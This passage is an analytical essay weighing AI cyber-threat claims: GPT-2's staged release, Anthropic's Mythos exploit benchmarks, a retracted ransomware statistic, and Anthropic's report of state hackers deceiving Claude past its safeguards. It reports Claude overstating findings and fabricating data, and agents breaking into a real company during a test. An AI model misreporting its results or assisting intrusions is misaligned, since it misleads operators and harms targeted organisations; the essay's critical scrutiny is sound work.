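Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which had released its own text generator in stages. He told MIT Technology Review that the gradual process was admirable but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Clark answered that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if none existed, somebody had to create them. This is a reasonable defence of the procedure, but it would hold even if GPT-2 were not dangerous. In its February announcement,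 OpenAI had called the decision an experiment and said it was unsure whether the decision was right. Many headlines mentioned the danger but left out this doubt, so a good part of the exaggeration came from the news coverage.

When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen discussion of GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. Its partners had found that misuse was possible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute adapted the model to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism, and people surveyed by Cornell University rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10. The 774-million-parameter version had scored 6.72, and OpenAI cited this small difference as a reason to release the full model. It also acknowledged that it could not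 know of every threat and that misuse would become more likely as such models became more reliable.

GPT-2 probably did less harm in 2019 than OpenAI had feared, but the company had described the harm as a possibility, looked for signs of it, and released the model when few appeared. By Kaufmann's criteria, this is closer to ordinary conservatism than to threat inflation.

### What Anthropic said about Mythos

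Anthropic's claims in 2026 were more specific. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that Mythos could find previously unknown vulnerabilities (software mistakes that an attacker could use) in every major operating system and web browser, and then write exploits (working attacks) for them. Many of the vulnerabilities were ten or twenty years old, and the oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model to find a way into a system overnight and woken up to a working exploit.

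The biggest change was in building exploits. Anthropic gave its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, a set of flaws in the code Firefox uses to run web scripts, and it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos did so 181 times. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) called this ability one of the primary reasons for restricting the model. Anthropic said it had not trained Mythos specifically for hacking, and that the skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning.

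Readers could check little of this in April, because more than 99 per cent of the flaws had no patch yet and publishing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues conceded that this made some claims hard to verify. For a number of flaws, they published a cryptographic hash of a document they were withholding. A hash is a short code that does not reveal the document's contents but changes if anyone alters them. They promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers, so that anyone could confirm that it matched its hash. A match proves that Anthropic had the findings when it said it did, but not how serious the thousands of other flaws were. For those, Anthropic relied on a sample of 198 reports. Security contractors it had hired reviewed them and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of cases.

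### Project Glasswing and who gained from it

Anthropic gave Mythos to a group it called Project Glasswing, so that members could repair important software before other labs' models reached the same level. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in June.

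The partners got a head start in fixing their own products, which also benefited the people who use them. Early access to the most talked-about hacking model was also useful to security vendors such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered Mythos to participants through their cloud services. Anthropic gained a close working relationship with some of the world's largest buyers of AI. The list price was $25 per million input tokens (chunks of text) and $125 per million output tokens. If, as is likely, that was more than the cost of running the model, the credits cost Anthropic less than $100 million. Smaller software makers and rival security firms had to wait for access.

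Most of the early good news about the project therefore came from parties with a stake in it. In May, Anthropic said that the partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, and that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Such numbers are more believable because companies have little to gain from exaggerating the faults in their own software. But Anthropic reported most of the flaws as a single total, which meant few partners had to disclose an embarrassing figure of their own.

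### The independent tests

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to capture the whole network, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

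The simulated network had no defenders monitoring it, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. This finding is considerably narrower than the claims in much of the news coverage, but it is still serious because many real organisations are small and weakly defended.

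A month later the institute tested a newer version. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reported that it captured the network in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation, which the first version had failed to complete, in three of ten. Shah presented this as Mythos gaining new abilities. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), however, Glasswing partners had been using the stronger version since 7 April, and some early tests had used an older one. Some sceptics who saw no difference between Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were comparing GPT-5.5 with the weaker version.

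In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested only whether models could turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. They collected 898 known flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel and Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, they gave a model the code, a description of the flaw, an input that triggers it, and two hours to build an attack that ran unauthorised commands. The model had to retrieve a hidden value to prove success, and an AI judge then checked that it had used the intended flaw and not an easier one nearby. The researchers ran the main test with standard protections off, then retested each success with them on.

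| Model | Working exploits, protections off (of 898) | Of those, still working with protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 (open weights) | 4 | 0 |

Mythos's success rate of 17 per cent understates what it did, because some of the flaws cannot lead to this kind of attack. The researchers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws can, so Mythos succeeded on roughly a quarter of those it could have exploited this way. The protections stopped most of the attacks, but stopped Mythos less often than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel, however, with 22 successes to Mythos's 12.

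ExploitGym is not fully independent of the labs. Its authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, although Wang and colleagues state that the academic authors designed the benchmark and the method. They ran the Mythos tests with Anthropic, gave Mythos an extra file of instructions, and used only an Anthropic model to judge its results. In a check against human experts, that judge wrongly accepted 2 of 28 attacks that had used a different flaw. If it erred at the same rate on Mythos, about five of the 157 successes should not count, which would not change the ranking. The effect of the extra instructions is harder to estimate.

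Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them testing exploit building, and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (range 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (range 1 to 5). On this evidence, Anthropic's claim of a leap in exploit building was accurate.

### Whether smaller models could find the same flaws

Within two days of the announcement, the security company AISLE had published a challenge to the other half of the claim, that the model was unusually good at finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and gave it to eight small, cheap models, most of which anyone can download. All eight recognised a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but only one worked out the full logic of the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw.

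Giving a model only the relevant code removes most of the search. Mythos started from whole projects, while the small models got the right function and some hints about how it worked. A reader then pointed out that one of the small models still reported a flaw after the code had been fixed. A model that reports a flaw in both versions has not shown that it can tell them apart. When Fort tested six cheap models on both versions, only one was right every time, and three reported a flaw in the repaired code on every run.

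Fort acknowledged these limits and called the results Anthropic described real, but objected to the idea that such work depends on one restricted model. Fort argued that a company's advantage lies in the system built around a model. AISLE sells such a system, and its record supported the argument. Before Mythos existed, its finds included all twelve vulnerabilities fixed in one release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. AISLE later reported three more flaws in FreeBSD that it found after Anthropic had finished scanning it. These flaws show that Anthropic's search was incomplete, but they are little evidence of what a small model can do alone, because AISLE found them with its full system.

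The Decoder, a technology news site, covered the replications under a headline about the myth of Mythos crumbling. The article itself was more careful, noting that Mythos might still be better at building working exploits.

### What maintainers found in the reports

Software maintainers ultimately decide whether a reported flaw is real, and the best-known verdict came from the maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool that runs in billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos but never received it, and someone else ran the scan. The resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the curl team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability, while three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. He concluded that the hype around the model had been "primarily marketing".

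The rest of the post is less dismissive. Other AI tools had already examined curl and led to between two and three hundred fixes in the previous eight to ten months, so Mythos was searching code that had already been checked and fixed. Stenberg warned that a project which had never used such tools would probably find a huge number of flaws, and thought that Mythos might do better on other code. One retelling, flyingpenguin's *cURL Toe to Toe With Mythos*, quotes Stenberg saying that the report "felt like nothing". In the original, those words describe the length of the list, which had five items when the team had expected far more. The retelling deflates the threat by omitting this qualification, the same method the GPT-2 headlines used.

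Results elsewhere were stronger. The Hacker News reported that by late May, Anthropic's scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects had flagged 6,202 flaws as serious, and reviewers had confirmed that rating for 1,094 of them. Most of the rest were still awaiting review, so the confirmed count is the more reliable figure, and it is already large. Anthropic said some maintainers had asked it to slow down to give them time to write patches.

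A high count of flaws can also reflect heavy spending on the search. Epoch AI found that publicly registered serious flaws at 21 notable organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing had paid for an enormous amount of searching, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI judged that Mythos's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and ranked flaws better, which saves time for the people who check them.

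Curl's experience later in the year is also inconclusive. In early October the project announced a release to fix 22 vulnerabilities, including only its third high-severity one since 2021 (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). The maintainers had refused all vulnerability reports in July to get some rest. In November a free scanning service run by Anthropic sent them 45 suspected vulnerabilities at once. They accepted five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Stenberg wrote that the reports were good but labelled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. Anthropic does not say which model the service uses. Still, Anthropic's 89 per cent agreement with hired reviewers in April is hard to reconcile with curl's acceptance of 11 per cent of the reports. Part of the explanation is that curl had recently raised its standard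 for what counts as a vulnerability.

### Was the withholding an advertisement?

Those who see withholding the models as marketing argue that a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is telling customers that the product is powerful. In their view, journalists then repeat the claim for free, and critics who denounce the danger spread it further, a pattern known as criti-hype. Restricted access also makes the product look exclusive and prevents outsiders from testing the claim. Stenberg called the April announcement "an amazingly successful marketing stunt".

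Anthropic gave up sales by holding back Mythos Preview, which makes its warning more credible, since a claim deserves more belief when it costs the party making it money. OpenAI can't use this defence for GPT-2, because it had no product to sell in 2019 and lost no revenue by waiting. Anthropic did lose revenue, but the amount is hard to measure. It went without general sales of its best model for two months, though it still charged partners that had used up their credits. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported that the successors launched in June cost less than half as much. Mythos Preview may therefore have been too expensive for a mass market, in which case Anthropic gave up less than it appeared to.

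Anthropic's next actions are more informative. If the danger had been a pretext, the company could have sold the same model without restrictions once attention had peaked. Instead, on 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) described as the first model of its type open to everyone. Anthropic had added safeguards that pass questions on some risky topics to a weaker model. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, went only to approved organisations. In the same announcement, Anthropic admitted that the filters were stricter than ideal and would sometimes block harmless requests, which paying customers dislike. It later interrupted access to Fable 5, and when it redeployed the model it promised more testing with the US government before future releases. Five months after the first launch, security teams still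 had to apply for the advanced hacking abilities of Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. These actions are consistent with sincere concern, although a restricted tier also makes a good premium product.

The speed with which rivals approached Mythos is evidence for both sides. GPT-5.5 came close to it on ExploitGym within weeks. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the AI Security Institute found that both models substantially exceeded a forecast it had already raised in February. Open-weight models were further behind, and GLM-5.1 managed only four exploits in the May results. But a seven-month lead over the trend, counted from April, would be gone by about November. Anyone who took the April announcement to mean that only Anthropic had such a model was soon wrong. However, Anthropic had said it wanted defenders to act before similar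 models became widely available, and the rivals' quick arrival made the head start more valuable for that purpose.

OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public with safety filters, which raises the harder question of whether Anthropic could have done the same with Mythos in April. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's usual filters on, the filters blocked every attempt to build an exploit under the standard instructions, 88 per cent of them before the model had taken any action. Anthropic said it needed the time to make its own filters strong enough, and nobody outside the company can check whether two months was the right amount. Blocking attempts under one standard set of instructions also doesn't show that filters would stop someone determined to get round them.

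The publicity was valuable to Anthropic and may have influenced how the company told the story, as critics say of AI warnings in general. The tests still support what it said about exploits. The company had less support for presenting the discovery of old flaws as a sign of a new era, since other AI systems were already finding many such flaws.

### Why GPT-2 is a poor guide to Mythos

GPT-2 is weak evidence that the warning about Mythos is a false alarm, mainly because the two warnings were about different kinds of fact. Sceptics often cite GPT-2 as a precedent, arguing that a lab called a model too dangerous, released it nine months later, and nothing happened. OpenAI was predicting how people might behave once they had a machine that wrote passable text. Spammers and propagandists could already write, or hire writers, and GPT-2's output still needed a lot of correction. Anthropic reported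 what its model had already done to real software. Maintainers could confirm the flaws it reported one by one, and a government institute could try the model against a test network. There was no comparable test of GPT-2's danger in 2019.

The GPT-2 warning was also more premature than mistaken. OpenAI had said that misuse would become more likely as models improved, and in 2024 it reported that covert influence campaigns linked to Russia, China and other countries had used its newer models to write posts and comments. By its account the campaigns reached few people, but this was roughly the misuse it had described five years earlier. GPT-2's harmlessness shows that a model of that quality was safe enough to release, but not that a model with different and much greater abilities would be.

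The absence of a catastrophe after the wider releases of 2026 is, by itself, weak evidence about how dangerous Mythos was. The public got GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 with filters, after defenders had spent weeks repairing software, so their release did not test what an unrestricted Mythos would have done in April. The absence of a catastrophe doesn't prove that Anthropic's precautions worked either, because the outcome would have been the same if the threat had been exaggerated. How such models behave when someone removes the filters is better evidence, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into a real company's systems during an ExploitGym test.

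## Two 2025 reports of attacks carried out with AI

In November 2025, security researchers criticised two claims about how hackers were using AI. The MIT Sloan School of Management and the vendor Safe Security had claimed in a working paper that AI drove about 80 per cent of ransomware attacks. Anthropic had reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group used its model Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign. Both claims came from organisations that could profit from alarm, as could the contractors who warned of cyberwar around 2010. MIT Sloan soon took the paper down. Anthropic corrected one number and stood by the rest of its report, and a committee of the US Congress held a hearing centred on its account.

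### How the paper arrived at 80 per cent

In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) attributed 2,272 of the 2,811 ransomware events they had recorded for 2024, or 80.83 per cent, to "threat actors utilizing AI". Readers could reconstruct both numbers from two lists in the paper, one counting attacks by ten criminal groups and the other naming 29 hackers and groups said to use AI.

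| Group | Attacks in 2024 | On the paper's list of AI users |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes |
| Play | 340 | No |
| Akira | 314 | Yes |
| Medusa | 199 | No |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 155 | Yes |
| Cactus | 93 | Yes |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes |
| FunkSec | 74 | Yes |

The ten groups' attacks add up to 2,811, so the figure covers only these groups, not ransomware in general. The eight groups marked "Yes" account for 2,272 of those attacks. The calculation does not include checking any attack for signs of AI. If one gang member had once asked a chatbot to correct the English in a ransom note, this method would have counted every attack by that gang as AI-driven.

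A different choice of groups would have changed the answer. Several firms monitor the websites where gangs name their victims, and they counted more than 5,000 victims for 2024. Even if the eight groups had used AI every time, their attacks would make up less than half of that total. The paper is also inconsistent about the groups. The table's heading labels all ten "AI associated", which by the same method would make the share 100 per cent. The table also lists 117 attacks by RansomHub in 2023, although that group first appeared in February 2024.

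The evidence for putting groups on the list was thin. For four of the eight, Siegel and colleagues cited general profiles by the US government's cybersecurity agency. For Akira, they cited a web page whose title described the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", a forecast that isn't evidence of what Akira did in 2024. The evidence was strongest for FunkSec, because the security company Check Point had published research on the group's use of AI, but FunkSec carried out only 74 of the 2,272 attacks.

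Siegel and colleagues also treated ordinary criminal behaviour as a sign of AI. They wrote that LockBit's software used AI models to choose when to strike, and described attacks that often came at night, at weekends and on holidays. Human criminals prefer those hours too, because fewer people are at work to notice, so the timing is about as likely without AI as with it. Siegel and colleagues described NotPetya and WannaCry, another piece of malware from 2017, as AI-powered, although both spread by following fixed instructions.

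### The vendor's part in the paper, and its withdrawal

Two of the paper's four authors worked for Safe Security, one of them as its co-founder. The title page showed their employer but left out that Michael Siegel, the first author and director of MIT Sloan's cybersecurity programme, was also listed on Safe Security's Technical Advisory Board. The company's About Us page lists joint research with MIT going back to 2018.

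The paper recommended AI that measures a company's exposure to attack, citing an article on the website of Safe Security, which sells such a platform. Safe Security raised $70 million for the platform in July 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Safe reels in $70M for its cyber risk analysis platform* (2025). The paper was circulating by then, but there is no public evidence that it influenced the investors.

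Other people repeated the figure in stronger words, although the method could at most support a statement about gangs that had used AI for something. An MIT Sloan article ran under the headline "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", which is preserved in Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) wrote on a security news site that AI had "powered" more than 2,272 attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". The original paper also contributed to the exaggeration, because its summary described AI as "automating entire attack sequences".

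Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" in posts quoted in TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. He objected that it described almost every major ransomware group as using AI "without any evidence", and added that this was untrue of many groups he monitored. Readers could not check his monitoring, but they could see the problem with the arithmetic without it. Beaumont overstated one detail when he said that Emotet, malware the paper used as an example, had not existed for many years. Police took it down in 2021, but criminals revived it and were still using it in 2023. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, wrote that the paper's title had made him burst out laughing and that the methodology was even funnier.

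MIT Sloan replaced the paper with a note saying that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel told reporters that its main points were that ransomware gangs were using AI more, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare. The first point may well be right, but the second is hard to reconcile with a figure given to two decimal places. The school also rewrote its article. The new version, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, still presents AI as a regular part of cyberattacks but no longer gives a percentage.

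### The campaign Anthropic described

Anthropic's 13-page report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025, describes a single operation that the company observed through its own service. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the authorities and affected organisations. It attributed the activity to a group it named GTG-1002 and called Chinese state-sponsored.

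The group pursued about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, and Transformer's *Silicon Valley should put the mask back on* puts the number at four. The operators deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. They chose the targets and approved each move to a more serious stage, and Claude carried out the tasks in between, often for hours.

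Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the "tactical work". It said the operation was, as far as it knew, the first documented large-scale cyberattack conducted largely without human intervention. In a shorter web summary with the same title, Anthropic added that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each hacking campaign.

### What the 80 to 90 per cent measures

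Anthropic based the estimate on the volume, speed and pattern of requests, but never defined a unit of work, and the result depends heavily on the unit. In one of its two worked examples, Claude was active for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Claude's share was between 86 and 99 per cent if measured by time, but close to zero if measured by decisions about whether to go further, because people made those decisions. The web summary also widened the claim from "tactical work" to "the campaign", saying that AI performed 80 to 90 per cent of it. "Tactical work" plausibly leaves out choosing the victims and building the software that directed Claude, both of which people did.

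Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only what happened on Claude. Any time the operators spent planning elsewhere, testing a stolen password or using another company's model would not appear in its records. The estimate is therefore likely to be too high, though nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

Some of this unseen work may have been substantial, because the operators had to check everything Claude reported. In the report, Anthropic wrote that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The need to check everything is hard to reconcile with a few minutes of human attention per stage. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The web summary used milder language, with Claude described as a system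 that "didn't always work perfectly" and occasionally made such mistakes, and it omitted the word "frequently".

The summary also said at first, wrongly, that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The next day Anthropic changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second" and recorded the change at the foot of the page. The original figure was hundreds of times too high, but the lower rate still supports part of the company's argument. No person types several requests a second, so software was sending them. The rate doesn't show how much of the planning people had put into that software beforehand.

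Anthropic described the group as highly sophisticated but said it relied overwhelmingly on common, freely available tools. Anthropic saw no contradiction, because it thought the danger lay in an AI system that could coordinate ordinary tools at scale. Beaumont drew the opposite lesson, arguing that defenders already knew how to detect such tools. Both can be right. Familiar tools are easier to recognise, but an organisation that ignores security alerts will suffer more if attackers can attempt many more break-ins a day.

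### What outsiders could not check

Security firms that report a hacking campaign usually publish indicators of compromise, traces such as web addresses and file signatures that let other organisations search their own networks for the same attackers. Anthropic's report included none, and it did not name the victims or the tools. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in blaming China but gave no evidence.

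The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collects criticism of the paper. A researcher who writes as djnn found almost nothing in it that a threat report normally contains, and concluded that it "smells like bullshit". A consultant rated it "90% Flex 10% Value" because it dwelt on what Claude could do for an intruder and gave defenders nothing to look for. Another consultant, Daniel Card, called it "a marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

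Jacob Klein, who led Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology firms. Sharing them would help defenders, which answers much of Beaumont's complaint that the report contained no useful intelligence, but it doesn't help anyone else judge whether the account is true. Companies sometimes have good reasons to keep indicators private, such as to protect victims or avoid warning the attackers, but Anthropic had already banned the accounts before it published the report.

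A report by the security company Volexity showed that more openness was possible. In October 2025 Volexity described a group it believed to be linked to China and concluded with high confidence that the group used language models. It published its indicators and explained its reasoning. It acknowledged that no single piece of evidence could prove the use of AI, and relied on a combination that included the group's pace and its "nonsensical decisions". Anthropic had better evidence, because it could read in its own logs what Volexity had to infer from the attackers' traces, but it published less of that evidence.

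The charge of advertising has some basis in the text. Anthropic defended its continued release of models that hackers could misuse by saying that the same abilities made Claude "crucial for cyber defense". It advised security teams to try AI in their work and mentioned that its own investigators had used Claude extensively. The company had also oversold a model before. According to The Stack, its security chief claimed in 2024 that another Claude model could find complex vulnerabilities, but a researcher pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the flaw and the repair in the example.

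But the report also made Anthropic look bad. The company told its customers that spies had used deception to get past its safeguards, had used its product against companies and governments for some time before Anthropic noticed, and had succeeded in several cases. A firm inventing a story to sell security would have little reason to include these admissions, so they make the basic event more credible. They do less to support the 80 to 90 per cent figure, because a high figure made the product look more capable as well as more dangerous.

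The Grugq, a well-known security researcher, asked why Chinese hackers would need an American company's model if China was doing so well in AI. They may have preferred the best coding tool they could get. Sending a state operation through an American service was still careless, because it gave Anthropic a record of what they did. The company did not discuss why a capable intelligence service would take that risk. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* also notes a denial from China's foreign ministry, which said that China does not support hacking. The ministry would have said this whether or not China was responsible, so the denial is almost no evidence.

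### The charge of regulatory capture

The most prominent critic was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had responded to the report by telling people to "wake the f up" and make AI regulation a national priority. LeCun replied that Murphy was "being played by people who want regulatory capture" (rules that shut out rivals), and accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

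David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, had made a similar accusation a month earlier, saying Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that Sacks was responding to a post by the company's co-founder Jack Clark, and that he held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. The espionage report did not yet exist, so Sacks can't have been judging it, although The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* later presented the two accusations together.

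Clark called the accusation "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among the company's most important customers. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Amodei also claimed common ground with Vice President JD Vance and that Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, defended the company.

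The rules Anthropic supported are better evidence than anyone's account of its motives. In September 2025 it endorsed California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The heaviest duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the law affects Anthropic and its large rivals but not most start-ups. This counts against Sacks's version of the charge. LeCun's version is harder to test, because Meta was both a giant company and a leading publisher of open models. A rule requiring developers to monitor how people use their models would be easy for Anthropic, which runs Claude on its own service, and nearly impossible for anyone who lets people download a model and run it privately.

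Yet the espionage report never mentioned open models or asked for a new law. It recommended stronger safeguards, better detection and more information sharing between companies. The case alone does not show that open models are more dangerous, since the hackers used a closed one. A campaigner could use the case to argue that closed models are safer because the company eventually noticed and banned the accounts, or that they are no safer because the hackers broke in before the ban.

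LeCun and Sacks had interests as well. LeCun worked for Meta, which gave away its models and wanted to remain free to do so. Sacks came from venture capital and served an administration that opposed state AI laws. But LeCun's later conduct suggests that his objection to restrictions was sincere. In June 2026, after leaving Meta, he condemned the US government for blocking foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reported that he compared this with banning the printing press. The restrictions on Anthropic's models show how little control a company has over a government's response once it has alarmed that government, though they don't reveal what Anthropic wanted in 2025.

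LeCun claimed both that the study was dubious and that its purpose was commercial, but evidence for one claim was not evidence for the other. Even proof that Anthropic wanted regulatory capture would not settle whether hackers had used Claude.

### How Congress took up the report

Murphy used the report to argue for regulating AI companies, while House Republicans used it mainly to discuss China and national security. In its press release *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), the House Committee on Homeland Security called the campaign "AI-assisted, partially autonomous". That was milder than Anthropic's "AI-orchestrated" and probably closer to what the report documented.

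The hearing on 17 December was less restrained. "If we don't get this right, we're screwed," said Andy Ogles, who chaired one of the subcommittees, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2025) lists the head of Quantum Xchange, a company that sells protection against future quantum computers, among the witnesses. Anthropic's report had nothing to do with quantum computing, but an alarming incident had given a vendor in a related market a chance to address Congress that it could hardly have arranged on its own.

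These officials had more to gain from taking the report seriously than from testing it. A senator who wants a law, a committee that oversees homeland security and a party that is tough on China can each use the incident to support its position, but an adviser who wants AI companies to grow quickly has a reason to dismiss it. Their reactions are therefore a poor guide to the report's accuracy, and the hearing did not independently confirm it.

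### What later evidence showed

Anthropic has since published many more cases. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises Anthropic's study of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to write malware or similar tools. Unlike the 80 per cent claim, this figure is based on what people did with the AI, but it covers only users whom Anthropic caught, so it doesn't measure what share of all attacks involve AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further operations that the company had disrupted up to August 2026. The additional cases make the 2025 report less unusual, though they all come from Anthropic, which has a stake in the subject.

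Evidence from governments and other firms supports the broader claim that capable hackers were using AI. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malware that queried a language model while it ran, and linked it to Russian military hackers. Google described the same malware in November, a week before Anthropic's report. In February 2026 Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking criminal with limited skills had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries. The criminal usually gave up on well-defended networks. This roughly matched Anthropic's prediction that less experienced attackers would soon be able to carry out large-scale attacks. Amazon, however, is a major investor in Anthropic and sells its own AI services. These cases make Anthropic's account more plausible but don't confirm it, because none of them concerns GTG-1002.

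Independent tests give a rough idea of how much Claude could have done alone. Claude Opus 4.6, which was newer than any model GTG-1002 could have used, got only halfway on average through the AI Security Institute's undefended test network. An older model might therefore have carried out long stretches of a real attack but would often have needed people to get it past obstacles. This fits Anthropic's detailed account, in which people gave approvals and Claude invented results, better than the phrase "without human intervention".

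In late 2025 several researchers argued that AI agents could not yet perform multi-step attacks without human input. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* shows that experts disagreed about this at the time. By April 2026, the institute had watched Claude Mythos Preview capture the whole simulated network. The researchers may have been right about September 2025, but the limit they described did not last.

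### Why only one claim collapsed

The MIT Sloan paper depended more on its doubtful number than Anthropic's report did. Without the 80 per cent figure, the paper offered a general warning that criminals were using AI, which many others had already given. Without its figure of 80 to 90 per cent, Anthropic still reported that hackers had used a commercial AI model against about 30 organisations and got into several. Anthropic could see this in its logs, had notified people who could contradict it, and disclosed failures that made both its product and its safeguards look worse.

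Siegel and colleagues, by contrast, claimed to have measured something they had only assumed. By Kaufmann's tests, they accepted weak evidence of danger and went well beyond what disinterested experts found plausible. Safe Security's involvement was a reason to read the paper closely, but the paper would have been just as wrong if nobody connected with it had a commercial interest. Siegel also retreated to a more modest claim when critics challenged the original.

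Anthropic's account has also survived because the company published neither its logs nor its method of counting, so nobody can check its estimate. Siegel and colleagues published the table that allowed readers to find their mistake. Had they printed only the percentage and said that the data were confidential, the mistake might have lasted much longer. The lack of a refutation is therefore weak support for Anthropic's estimate and for the attribution to China. Anthropic could have strengthened both without identifying any victims by letting an outside body such as the AI Security Institute examine the logs and publish its own count.

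## Deaths linked to chatbots and how companies described them

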